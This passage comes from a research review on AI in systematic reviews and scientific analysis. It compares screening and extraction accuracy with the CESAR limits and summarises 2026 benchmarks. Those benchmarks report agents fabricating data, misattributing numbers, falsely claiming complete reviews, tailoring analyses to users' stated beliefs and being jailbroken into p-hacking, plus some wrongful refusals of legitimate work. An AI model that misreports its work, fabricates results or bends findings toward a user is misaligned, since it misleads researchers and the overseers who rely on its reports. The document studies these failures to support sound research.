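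The two parts of model risk, influence and consequence, correspond roughly to e and L in the break-even formula. Other evidence lowers e, the escape probability, by giving people a chance to notice an error, and the consequence determines L, the loss. In the invented review, a model that extracts all 800 values for a treatment guideline with nobody checking has high influence and high consequence. If a person also extracts every value and resolves the differences, the influence falls but the consequence stays the same.

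Under the guidance, a company whose model proves inadequate can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, introduce controls, change the model or narrow its use. Similarly, a team could keep a screening model that misses too many studies to be used unsupervised, as long as a person rereads the studies it rejects. The guidance sets no error limit for any level of risk, so a team that follows all seven steps still has to choose and justify its own limit.

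### How measured performance compares with the CESAR limits

Results for screening range from clear passes to clear failures. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on five reviews with between 18 and 68 eligible studies each. At the abstract stage, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, and all of them in at least one. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%, always below 95% and sometimes below the 80% boundary. Qwen also saved the most work, so a team choosing a model by hours saved would have chosen the one that missed the most studies.

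On full texts, Qwen's results ranged from 67% to 90%, and Gemini's worst was 83%. The researchers had told the models to keep an abstract if a criterion was unclear but to reject a full text if one was, which may explain part of the decline. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The tools in CESAR may not pass. Kallmes, Thurnham and colleagues, in *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review*, report a sensitivity of 82% to 97% for Nested Knowledge's screening tools, which use an older kind of machine learning. That range is above the futility boundary but mostly below 95%. The figures come from the developer, which is one reason for an outside test.

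Two models used in a published review fail the limits. Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, screened 1,888 records with two Llama models and compared the models' decisions on 150 of them with human decisions. Llama 3.3 found 54 of the 80 relevant records, a sensitivity of 67.5% (interval 56.6% to 76.8%), so it fails both limits. Llama 4 Scout found 64, or exactly 80%, and narrowly avoids the futility boundary. CESAR would drop it too, because its interval of 70.0% to 87.3% ends well below 95%.

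The researchers nevertheless described the models' performance as "strong and generally consistent". As a safeguard, people reviewed records on which the models disagreed or reported low confidence, but nobody rechecked relevant records that both models confidently rejected. The test sample also may not represent the rest of the records. The researchers say they drew it at random, yet 53% of its records were relevant, while only 21% of all records went on to full-text review.

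Sensitivity also depends on which records count as true cases. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to screen abstracts for a review of treatments for anhedonia, a loss of pleasure. The model kept every study that the reviewers finally included, but in one update of the review it kept only 7 of the 12 records that people had passed to full-text screening, a sensitivity of 58%. Whether that run meets a sensitivity limit therefore depends on the measure. Final inclusion matters more for a review's conclusions, but that update included only two studies, so finding both is weak evidence of the model's sensitivity.

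A model can also reach high sensitivity by rejecting very few records. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes a model with 97.1% sensitivity and 37.7% specificity. That sensitivity would satisfy CESAR's rules for abstracts, but the model would keep about 3,090 ineligible records in the invented review. A newer model does not necessarily miss fewer studies. In one review of 3,146 papers, GPT-3.5 found 95.8% of the relevant ones with a specificity of 11.6%, while GPT-4 found 87.5% with a specificity of 85.5%.

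More recent models show a similar trade-off. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro when high sensitivity is crucial and GPT-5 when avoiding false positives matters more. Gemini would fit CESAR's rules for abstracts better. *AI-Assisted Systematic Review* applied a stricter standard to GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the abstracts for 25 Cochrane reviews. The researchers called the tool highly useful only if every eligible study ranked in the top 500 or the top 15%. They concluded that people still need to read all the abstracts.

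Models fall further short of the limits in data extraction. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, a model's average accuracy was 92.0%, ranging from 100% for participants' height and weight to 57.6% for the time since infection. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found an average accuracy of 72.9%. About a quarter of the cost figures were incorrect, and the extracted data had at least one mistake for every study. Accuracy is not quite the same as CESAR's extraction sensitivity, but neither average is near 97%.

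*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic studies. At least one model was correct in over 90% of fields for some kinds of information and about 84% for others. These figures overstate the accuracy a user would get, because when the models disagree someone still has to find out which is right. But most of the errors were small omissions, such as a missing range, which would probably not count as major by CESAR's standards.

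Fabricated values are a smaller share of extraction errors but can be more damaging. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues) reports seven fabricated values in the output of ChatGPT and the research tool Elicit, about 4% of the extracted data. If all seven counted as major errors, they alone would exceed CESAR's 3% boundary.

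The worst extraction results come from old models. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* that models extracted between 27.8% and 80.7% of outcome values without error. The researchers ran the models in May and June 2024, but people did not finish judging the output until January 2026. CESAR's adaptive design is meant to avoid such delays. Repeated runs also disagreed. Even Claude 3 Sonnet, the most consistent model on outcome values, gave matching results across its three sessions only 65.6% of the time, so a test based on one run could have overstated or understated a model's accuracy.

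The six-review comparison by Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues came closest to the limit for major errors. The assisted process had a rate of 2.5%, which is within the 3% boundary but above the 2% margin. If errors were independent, the sample was large enough that even the lower end of the interval would be above 2%, so the process would fail on either reading of CESAR's rule. The human-only process had a rate of 2.7% and would also fail, so the rule can reject a tool that does no worse than current practice.

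## How often research agents fabricate or misreport results

Most of the error rates so far come from single steps, such as screening abstracts. Several benchmarks from 2026 test research agents that run whole projects, comparing each agent's report with its own files. They find misreporting in 3% to 84% of cases, depending on what they count and how hard their tasks are.

### Papers on unsolved problems

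*Into the Unknown* sets the hardest tasks. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One task is to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. All the experiments run on a computer. The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a description of what the follow-up paper must contain. It has internet access and no time limit, and for six of the tasks it can use eight high-end graphics processors.

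Each finished paper is graded on three conditions. Integrity means that the paper describes the work truthfully, for example that every number traces back to a log. Completeness means that the paper, code and records are all there, and sufficiency means that the work meets the standard the scientist set. Under strict grading, a paper counts as valid only if it passes every criterion for all three conditions. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents under test. It graded each paper four times, and a paper passed a criterion only if it did so in at least three of the four gradings.

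None of the 135 papers was valid. One was complete, none met the scientists' standard, and 114 (84%) failed on integrity.

| Agent | Papers passing all integrity criteria (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of them | Average share of integrity criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
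| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

A paper had to meet all of its roughly 18 integrity criteria to pass, so the share of papers that failed is higher than the share of criteria missed. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would still miss at least one in 60% of its papers. But strict grading explains little of the failure rate of the six weakest agents, which missed about a third or more of the criteria. Lowering the pass mark to 90% would let only ten more papers pass, all from the three strongest agents.

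The difficulty of the problems excuses failures on sufficiency more than failures on integrity, because an agent that could not solve its problem could still pass the integrity condition by saying so. The instructions also stated the rules of conduct in advance. But hard problems give an agent more failures to report, and so more chances to misreport them. A research team that asks an agent to rerun a standard analysis should expect a lower rate than 84%, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much lower.

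The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 papers. In 85 papers the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only 15 misreported the results of the method they used for comparison, and only 2 presented values typed into the code as if the agent had computed them. Many papers failed in more than one way.

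The agents also assessed their own work poorly. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and asked it to assess its work, up to five times, until it judged the paper complete. They then read a random sample of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. For instance, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods in two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included them in only one. The model then based its completion check on the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started.

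In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. The resulting research is disappointing but can be honest. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed an efficiency target and did worse than the existing method on three other materials, and it made those results the focus of its paper. In 21 runs, the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission, which is overclaiming if the paper still describes the original scope.

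Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that longer runs had lower integrity scores, but that the pattern disappeared after accounting for the agent and the problem. The slower agents tended to be the weaker ones, so cutting a run short probably wouldn't make its report more truthful.

### Misattributed numbers and a more lenient judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested in two ways whether the 84% was the share of papers with invented data. They first went through all 540 gradings (four for each of the 135 papers). Agents most often failed the criteria that compared the paper with the work. They failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers were traceable, but only 1% of those on values typed into the code. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

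They also labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction mistakes. Of the remaining 211, 158 could be traced to the right result, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and 6 did not appear at all. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, were misattributed. They deliberately included many easy-to-trace numbers in the sample, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

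Some of the misattributions would seriously mislead a reader. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the older method that the new one was meant to improve on. In other cases, an agent reported a standard deviation as a mean, or gave the result of one run as the average of several. Searching the files for the number would not expose these errors, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that also compares the words around each number with the labels in the files.

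In the same data, after correction for the sampling, roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers had no support from the right result. If a fifth of those have no source at all, about one number in 20 is unsourced. This is closer to a fabrication rate than the 84% is, but it is based on six numbers, some of which may be quotations from earlier papers or values that the agent computed but didn't save.

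The hand labels may also understate fabrication, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one can match something by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of real claims to make values that were certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry somewhere in the files. One paper reported that its method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. This error is labeled "wrong source", but the agent may just as well have made the number up.

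The labels also do not cover claims about actions. A paper that reports ten repetitions when only nine took place describes work that never happened. This is fabrication in the sense used here, even if every result in the paper's tables is real. The 68 papers with false claims of completed work therefore remain a problem wherever their numbers came from.

The choice of judge matters too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Opus passed 7 of the 24 papers that Astra had failed and failed 1 of the 6 that Astra had passed. If the same proportions held for all 135 papers, about 84 would fail instead of 114 (62% instead of 84%). This estimate is very rough because Opus regraded only 30 papers, most of them once. The two judges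 also ran in different software, so the difference may not come from the models alone.

It isn't clear which judge is more accurate. *Into the Unknown* compared its grading with scientists' opinions, but asked them about the papers' direction, weaknesses and quality, not whether the numbers matched the logs. In a separate test on 52 papers, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 87% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5, the more lenient judge, did so for 69%. Each judge might favour models from its own company. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though the difference could be chance. But both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so GPT-6 Astra's lead probably doesn't come only from grading itself.

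A paper could also pass the official judge with many wrong numbers outside its main results, because the judge applied only two or three criteria per paper on whether numbers were traceable. The evidence supports the claim that most of these papers misdescribed their own work in at least one way, but not that most of them contained invented data.

The earlier *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a test of open-ended machine learning research, reported fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of its coding-agent cases. This figure also combines invented results with results that were invalid for other reasons. Its tasks and criteria differ from those behind the 84%, so the two figures are not evidence that nothing improved in a year. Within *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 passed no papers on integrity and Claude Opus 5.5 passed four.

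Selective reporting may be more common than these criteria show. The official judge found it in only 5% of the criteria that covered it. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another 2026 test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. An improvement reported this way can be mostly luck, even if every number in the report is real and traceable.

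### How a failed run turns into invented output

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce results from 30 published physics papers, starting from the text alone. Physicists at Peking University had first reproduced every result themselves, so the tasks were possible and had known answers. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, and no agent fully reproduced any paper. Agents did much better at describing a method than at getting its numbers right, with Codex scoring 78% for understanding the methods and 21% for the accuracy of its data.

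In several tasks the agents fabricated data, and Qiu and colleagues describe the same sequence each time:

1. The agent writes a plausible simulation, which then crashes, runs too slowly or fails to settle on an answer.
2. Instead of finding the cause, the agent fills the output files using a simplified formula, a hand-fitted curve or values typed into the code.
3. The files have the required format, so the deliverable looks complete.

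In one task, an agent had to simulate interacting quantum particles using a method that improves its answer through repeated sweeps. The agent wrote what looked like a full program, but the part that should have done the sweeps only repeated the warm-up. The figure scripts drew smooth decay curves from constants the agent had chosen instead of using the simulation's results, and the values in several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

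The instructions explicitly banned typed-in outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of such rules over a long run, as they write, debug and rewrite code. This explanation would fit the sequence of events, but the study did not test it against others.

Many of the agents' other failures were honest errors. In a task about laser pulses, one missing step moved the pulse outside the time window, so almost every reported intensity was zero. The code ran without an error message, and the agents rarely worked backward from a strange result to its cause. A wrong answer like this still comes from the computation the report describes, and someone who reruns the code can find the mistake. To catch an invented curve, a checker has to notice that the plotting script never reads the simulation's output.

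*PRBench* is useful for its account of how fabrication happens, but it does not give a fabrication rate. Its task is also harder than most everyday analysis, because the agent must reproduce a physics paper from its text within a few hours and a few gigabytes of memory. A researcher who gives an agent working code and a clean dataset prevents many of the crashes that can lead to fabrication.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested agents on 33 tasks that they could not complete honestly, so the right response was to stop and explain why. People who read the reports and logs found outright misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6%) across seven models. Including reports with serious flaws but no misconduct raises the figure to 34.2%.

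In the clearest case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to analyse sensor readings from industrial machines, but the data file contained only column names. It reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named machines that were not in the file and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. In another task, Kimi 2.5 Pro had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. It filled in a missing centrifuge speed and other details, and said they came from a comparison with the literature. A wrong quenching temperature in such a procedure could cause an accident.

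The test's standard instructions forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, though the software gave it a way to quit. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the three missing-data tasks with and without those instructions, three times for each of the seven models.

| Outcome in 63 runs | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the report with synthetic data | 36 (57.1%) | 35 (55.6%) |
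| Fabricated data without disclosing it | 13 (20.6%) | 2 (3.2%) |

Removing a few sentences from the prompt cut undisclosed fabrication to less than a sixth of its former rate, so a rate measured under pressure is a poor guide to use without it. Agents still made up data about as often, but they nearly always disclosed it. According to the abstract, all seven models generated data in these tasks. Each model may have done so at least once, but not in every run, since at least 14 of the 63 runs under pressure are in neither row.

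Disclosed synthetic data is not fabrication, because the reader can tell that the numbers are not measurements, but it can still do harm in a pipeline. Yang and colleagues found that agents often put the warning that data was synthetic in a separate section and left the main findings and recommendations unchanged. The warning is lost if the next step in the pipeline uses only the table of results.

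The 34.2% rate applies to impossible tasks, and most research tasks are possible. A team could estimate its own risk from how often its agents will encounter a missing file or an unreported value. In the hypothetical review of walking programmes, suppose 5% of the 800 values are missing from the trial papers and a model invents a number for a fifth of those. The analysis would then contain 8 fabricated values, or 1% of the 800. Both the 5% and the one-fifth are illustrative, and the team would have to measure the fabrication rate by testing its own prompt and model.

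### Work reported but not done

Agents also misreport their work on tasks that are possible to complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, in which agents are asked to review a folder of files and report how they did it. The five tasks include vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and checking a billing service for security problems. All the files in each task fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

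The measurement starts from the record of which files the agent opened. A file counts as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context, which is a lenient standard. Even so, the 12 models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files.

In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Together, these misleading runs made up 80.4% of incomplete runs (the figures don't add exactly because of rounding). In the other 19.6%, the agent said that the review was partial. About 55% of all runs, including complete ones, were misleading. Among incomplete runs, the misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model.

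Smyth and colleagues had hidden defects in the files to test whether overclaiming mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review did worst, missing 77%, but their users knew to look again. In the invented review, an agent that read 30 of the 40 eligible papers and said so would leave the team ten papers to read, but if it claimed to have read all 40, the team would unknowingly omit a quarter of the evidence.

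Reviewing files is more like literature work than solving an open physics problem is, so these results may apply better to a systematic review. But Smyth and colleagues used demanding cases, with large folders and the evidence for a defect spread over several files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to all agent tasks. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the benchmark harder for Anthropic's models.

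### Published papers and systems in use

There is less evidence from ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That percentage is of these episodes, not of all sessions, so it can't be compared with the 80% from OverclaimBench.

For published research, the largest study is an audit of references by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program looked up the database identifier attached to each reference and compared the record with the title in the citation. If they didn't match,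 it searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The reference counted as fabricated if none of them contained the work.

Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated, or about one in 24,000. They appeared in 2,810 papers, about one in 880. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in January and February 2026. CIDRAP gives a rise from 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers between 2023 and early 2026. Those figures must count fabricated references rather than the papers containing them, because one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000.

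The timing of the increase in fake references fits the spread of language models. Chatbots became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, and the sharpest increase began in mid-2024. Models are also known to invent references that look right, and the fakes in the audit were on topic, correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers. In one 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references that the program checked were made up.

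But the audit has no information on how these papers were written, so it can't show that AI caused the rise. Topaz and colleagues name other possible causes, including deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals the database covers, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. They found two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as unrelated as gene-editing tests and gut bacteria. AI use can overlap with these other causes, since a paper mill can use a language model.

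The count could be too high or too low. The program was right about 91% of the references it flagged, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are real. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers did not estimate how many fabricated references the program missed. They also left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the program could catch it only if the citation included another paper's identifier. The true rate is therefore probably higher than the count suggests, perhaps much higher.

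CIDRAP quotes the letter's estimate, from earlier studies, that models fabricate 30% to 69% of the references they generate on biomedical topics. Even the lower figure is about 7,000 times the rate in published papers. Both rates can be correct, because people still write or check most references, and many of the models in those studies were probably older ones. Neither rate is therefore much use for estimating the other. Fabricated references also tend to stay in print once published. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the team flagged remain uncorrected.

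The most relevant evidence on research agents already in use is an audit of Kosmos, an Edison Scientific system that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for hours before writing a report. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had independent scientists check 102 statements from its reports, and 79.4% were accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for those based on the literature, and 57.9% for those that interpreted or combined the findings. At the overall rate, about 41 of the 200 claims in the invented review would be wrong.

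Kosmos's developers organised this audit. The system dates from 2025, so a current one may do better. The audit counts honest errors, overclaims and fabrications together as inaccurate statements. The breakdown suggests spending the most time on the interpretation when checking such a report, since about two in five interpretive statements were wrong.

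## How often models bend an analysis toward what the user wants

In the Kosmos audit, statements that interpreted results were wrong most often. A user's hopes can also distort interpretation, even in a report that contains no invented numbers. Suppose the team reviewing walking programmes tells its model that it expects a benefit. The model has to choose between 12-week and 24-week results, keep or drop trials that lost many participants, use final blood pressure or the change since the start, include or exclude people on medication, and pick one of two standard ways of weighting the trials. Five choices with two options each make 32 possible analyses, and a reasonable statistician might defend any of them. If the model leans toward the options that favour walking, it can bias the conclusion even though each choice looks reasonable.

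Statisticians call this freedom of choice "researcher degrees of freedom". P-hacking means using it to get a significant result, typically by trying many analyses and reporting only one that was significant. If walking had no effect and the 32 analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%, compared with 5% for a single analysis. Analyses of the same trials overlap, so the real chance is lower than 81% but still above 5%. An analyst can unintentionally raise the chance of a false positive by making each choice after seeing the data. The statisticians Gelman and Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

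A model can also leave the analysis alone and change only the wording, so that "no clear effect" becomes "a promising trend".

### Requests for a significant result

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues at Stanford gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the data from four published political science studies. The studies had found little or no effect, so a large effect in an agent's report would be a warning sign. The researchers paired each of two descriptions of the research with each of four levels of pressure for a significant result.

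According to Balani and Panda's (2026) summary of the study in *Reporting Under Pressure*, the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. When a prompt described the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, however, they complied and tried many versions of the analysis. The estimates grew most where the research design left the most choice. Hall, one of the study's co-authors, recalls in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* that the agents "even scolded us for trying to p-hack" but were easy to jailbreak, meaning that the right wording got around their refusals.

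The wording may have worked because trying many analyses is good practice if the researcher reports all of them and p-hacking if the researcher reports only the best one. The request doesn't always make clear which will happen. But a model that refuses too readily may decline to run the analyses that would show how fragile a result is. *IntegrityBench* (2026), a test of 18 model variants, found both problems. Models failed about one time in three under the strongest pressure and also wrongly refused legitimate work.

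*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can give the user the desired conclusion while barely changing the estimates. The study built on an experiment in which 73 human teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each repeated the task 20 times with a neutral prompt, 20 times with a prompt stating a belief that the hypothesis was true, and 20 times with an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

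| Prompt | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select supportive results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With the instruction to select, the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. The agent mostly reached a verdict of "supported" by not setting a rule for the verdict in advance. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans set such a rule, for example requiring significant negative effects on at least four of six outcomes. With the instruction to select, 12 plans set no rule, and at least 10 of those runs ended in support. Only three runs openly loosened a standard. One of them counted the hypothesis as supported because 16 of 18 effects were in the predicted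 direction, whether or not they were significant.

A checker who reran Claude Code's code would have found nothing wrong with most of these reports. The error came when Claude Code summarized a table of mixed results in a one-word verdict, and a reader would have to compare that verdict with the whole table to notice it.

### When the user only states a belief

A researcher who would never ask a model for p-hacking may still mention what the study should find. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether this is enough to change the result. They gave each agent a persona, a short paragraph stating one of two opposing beliefs from a real scientific dispute, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. The four questions were how immigration affects public support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers'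 mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

Miao and colleagues tested four questions, running 20 agents per persona on each. Each agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 as its finding. On all four questions, the findings matched the agents' personas.

For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 of the human teams, whose views on the subject were on record. The estimated effect of a one-point rise in the immigrant share on welfare support differed by 2.8 percentage points between human teams with opposing views, and by 2.0 points between agents with opposing personas. Miao and colleagues put the agents' gap at 72% of the human one. When they shuffled the immigration figures between countries and survey years to remove any real link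 with welfare support, a gap of 0.8 points remained, which must have come from the agents' choices.

According to the logs, agents with opposing personas got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap between their results grew as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. In one case, two agents found almost the same weak negative association and responded in ways that would each look sensible in a published paper. The agent with the anti-immigration persona took it as consistent evidence, while the one with the pro-immigration persona suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and added controls.

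Most of these analyses passed review. GPT-5.4 found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, and the gaps above come only from those 137. People with PhD-level statistical training then judged 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of them (78%). The human reviewers agreed only modestly, so the 78% is rough. They saw a summary of the chosen analysis, as a journal's readers would, and not the 99 models the agent had discarded, so no reviewer could have detected the selection.

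Alizadeh and colleagues found almost no such effect. Their belief prompt described a social scientist who thinks immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favours tougher immigration laws. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, slightly away from the stated belief.

The studies used data from the same international survey, so the data cannot explain much of the disagreement. It may come from differences in the studies' designs or models. Miao and colleagues made every agent search for ten rounds and then pick one result, which gives a belief more chances to affect the result than averaging all the estimates does. They also compared two opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, and that belief matched the direction in which Claude Code's significant estimates already leaned. The models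 differed too, although Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps with Codex running GPT-5.4. Neither study separates these explanations. A team that lets an agent choose the headline result should probably assume that a stated belief can influence it.

### Whether agents vary less than human teams

Running an agent many times and looking at the spread of results can expose this kind of bias only if the runs differ about as much as independent researchers would. Otherwise, 20 matching answers may all reflect the same bias.

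Alizadeh and colleagues compared 20 runs of each agent with 20 of the human teams. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, and Codex produced about 18, which is close to the human number. To compare methods, they coded each statistical model on 174 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether it included a given country, and measured how much any two models overlapped. The median overlap was 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams, so Codex varied less than people did and Claude Code varied about as much. The paper's abstract describes Codex's diversity as matching that of the human teams, but this is true only of the number of analyses.

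In all three groups, most confidence intervals included zero, but the groups differed more in their significant results. Among the human teams, 22% of estimates were significantly negative and 19% significantly positive. For Claude Code, the shares were 19% and 4%, so someone who saw only its runs would think there was little case for a positive effect. The agents also overlapped more with each other (a median of 0.55) than either did with the human teams, which suggests that a second agent adds less variety than a second research group.

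### Comparing a result with the analyses nobody reported

Agents do have one advantage over people here, which is that software can log every analysis they try. Miao and colleagues use these logs for a statistic they call the m-value, short for multiverse value. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result this extreme. The m-value holds the data fixed and asks how often a different acceptable analysis would. For a reported result t,

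m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t)

Suppose agents produce 1,000 acceptable analyses of the walking trials, and 15 of them show a fall in blood pressure at least as large as the one the team reported. The m-value is then 2 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.03. If the team had picked its analysis at random from the 1,000, it would have had a 3% chance of getting an m-value that low.

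A procedure called Agentic Bootstrap builds the comparison set by running agents with opposing and neutral personas and keeping every analysis they try that passes review. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate, but the middle 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. That range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. The choice of analysis therefore added more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents, yet most papers report only the uncertainty from sampling.

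Miao and colleagues placed 897 analyses by the human teams in this distribution. If the teams had chosen their analyses at random, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among statistically significant human results, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by people.

A low m-value may not mean that anyone selected the result. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some of them may be extreme because the method was different. A low m-value also doesn't make a result wrong. If most agents overlook an important source of bias, the one analysis that deals with it will look like an outlier. The m-value also depends on the agents, prompts and personas used to build the comparison set, although a set built with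 Codex agreed with the original on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. The m-value is more useful as a reason to ask an author about the choice of analysis than as a pass/fail threshold.

### Changed facts and changed tone

Balani and Panda gave a model, which they do not name, four finished summaries of results, so it had no analysis to choose. For each summary, they varied only the instruction. The model had to describe the results neutrally, be completely honest about them, make the strongest positive case for them, or criticise them as harshly as possible. The summaries described a real effect, an apparent effect explained by another factor, a well-supported finding of no effect, and a study too small to settle the question. A second language model compared each of the 480 responses with the correct interpretation. In the table, the first figure is the share of responses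 with a wrong conclusion, and the figure in brackets is the share with a slanted tone.

| Results shown to the model | Neutral | Honest | Positive case | Harsh criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% (0%) | 0% (10%) | 3% (47%) | 97% (100%) |
| Effect explained by another factor | 0% (7%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (13%) | 0% (83%) |
| No effect, adequate sample | 0% (0%) | 0% (7%) | 0% (90%) | 7% (100%) |
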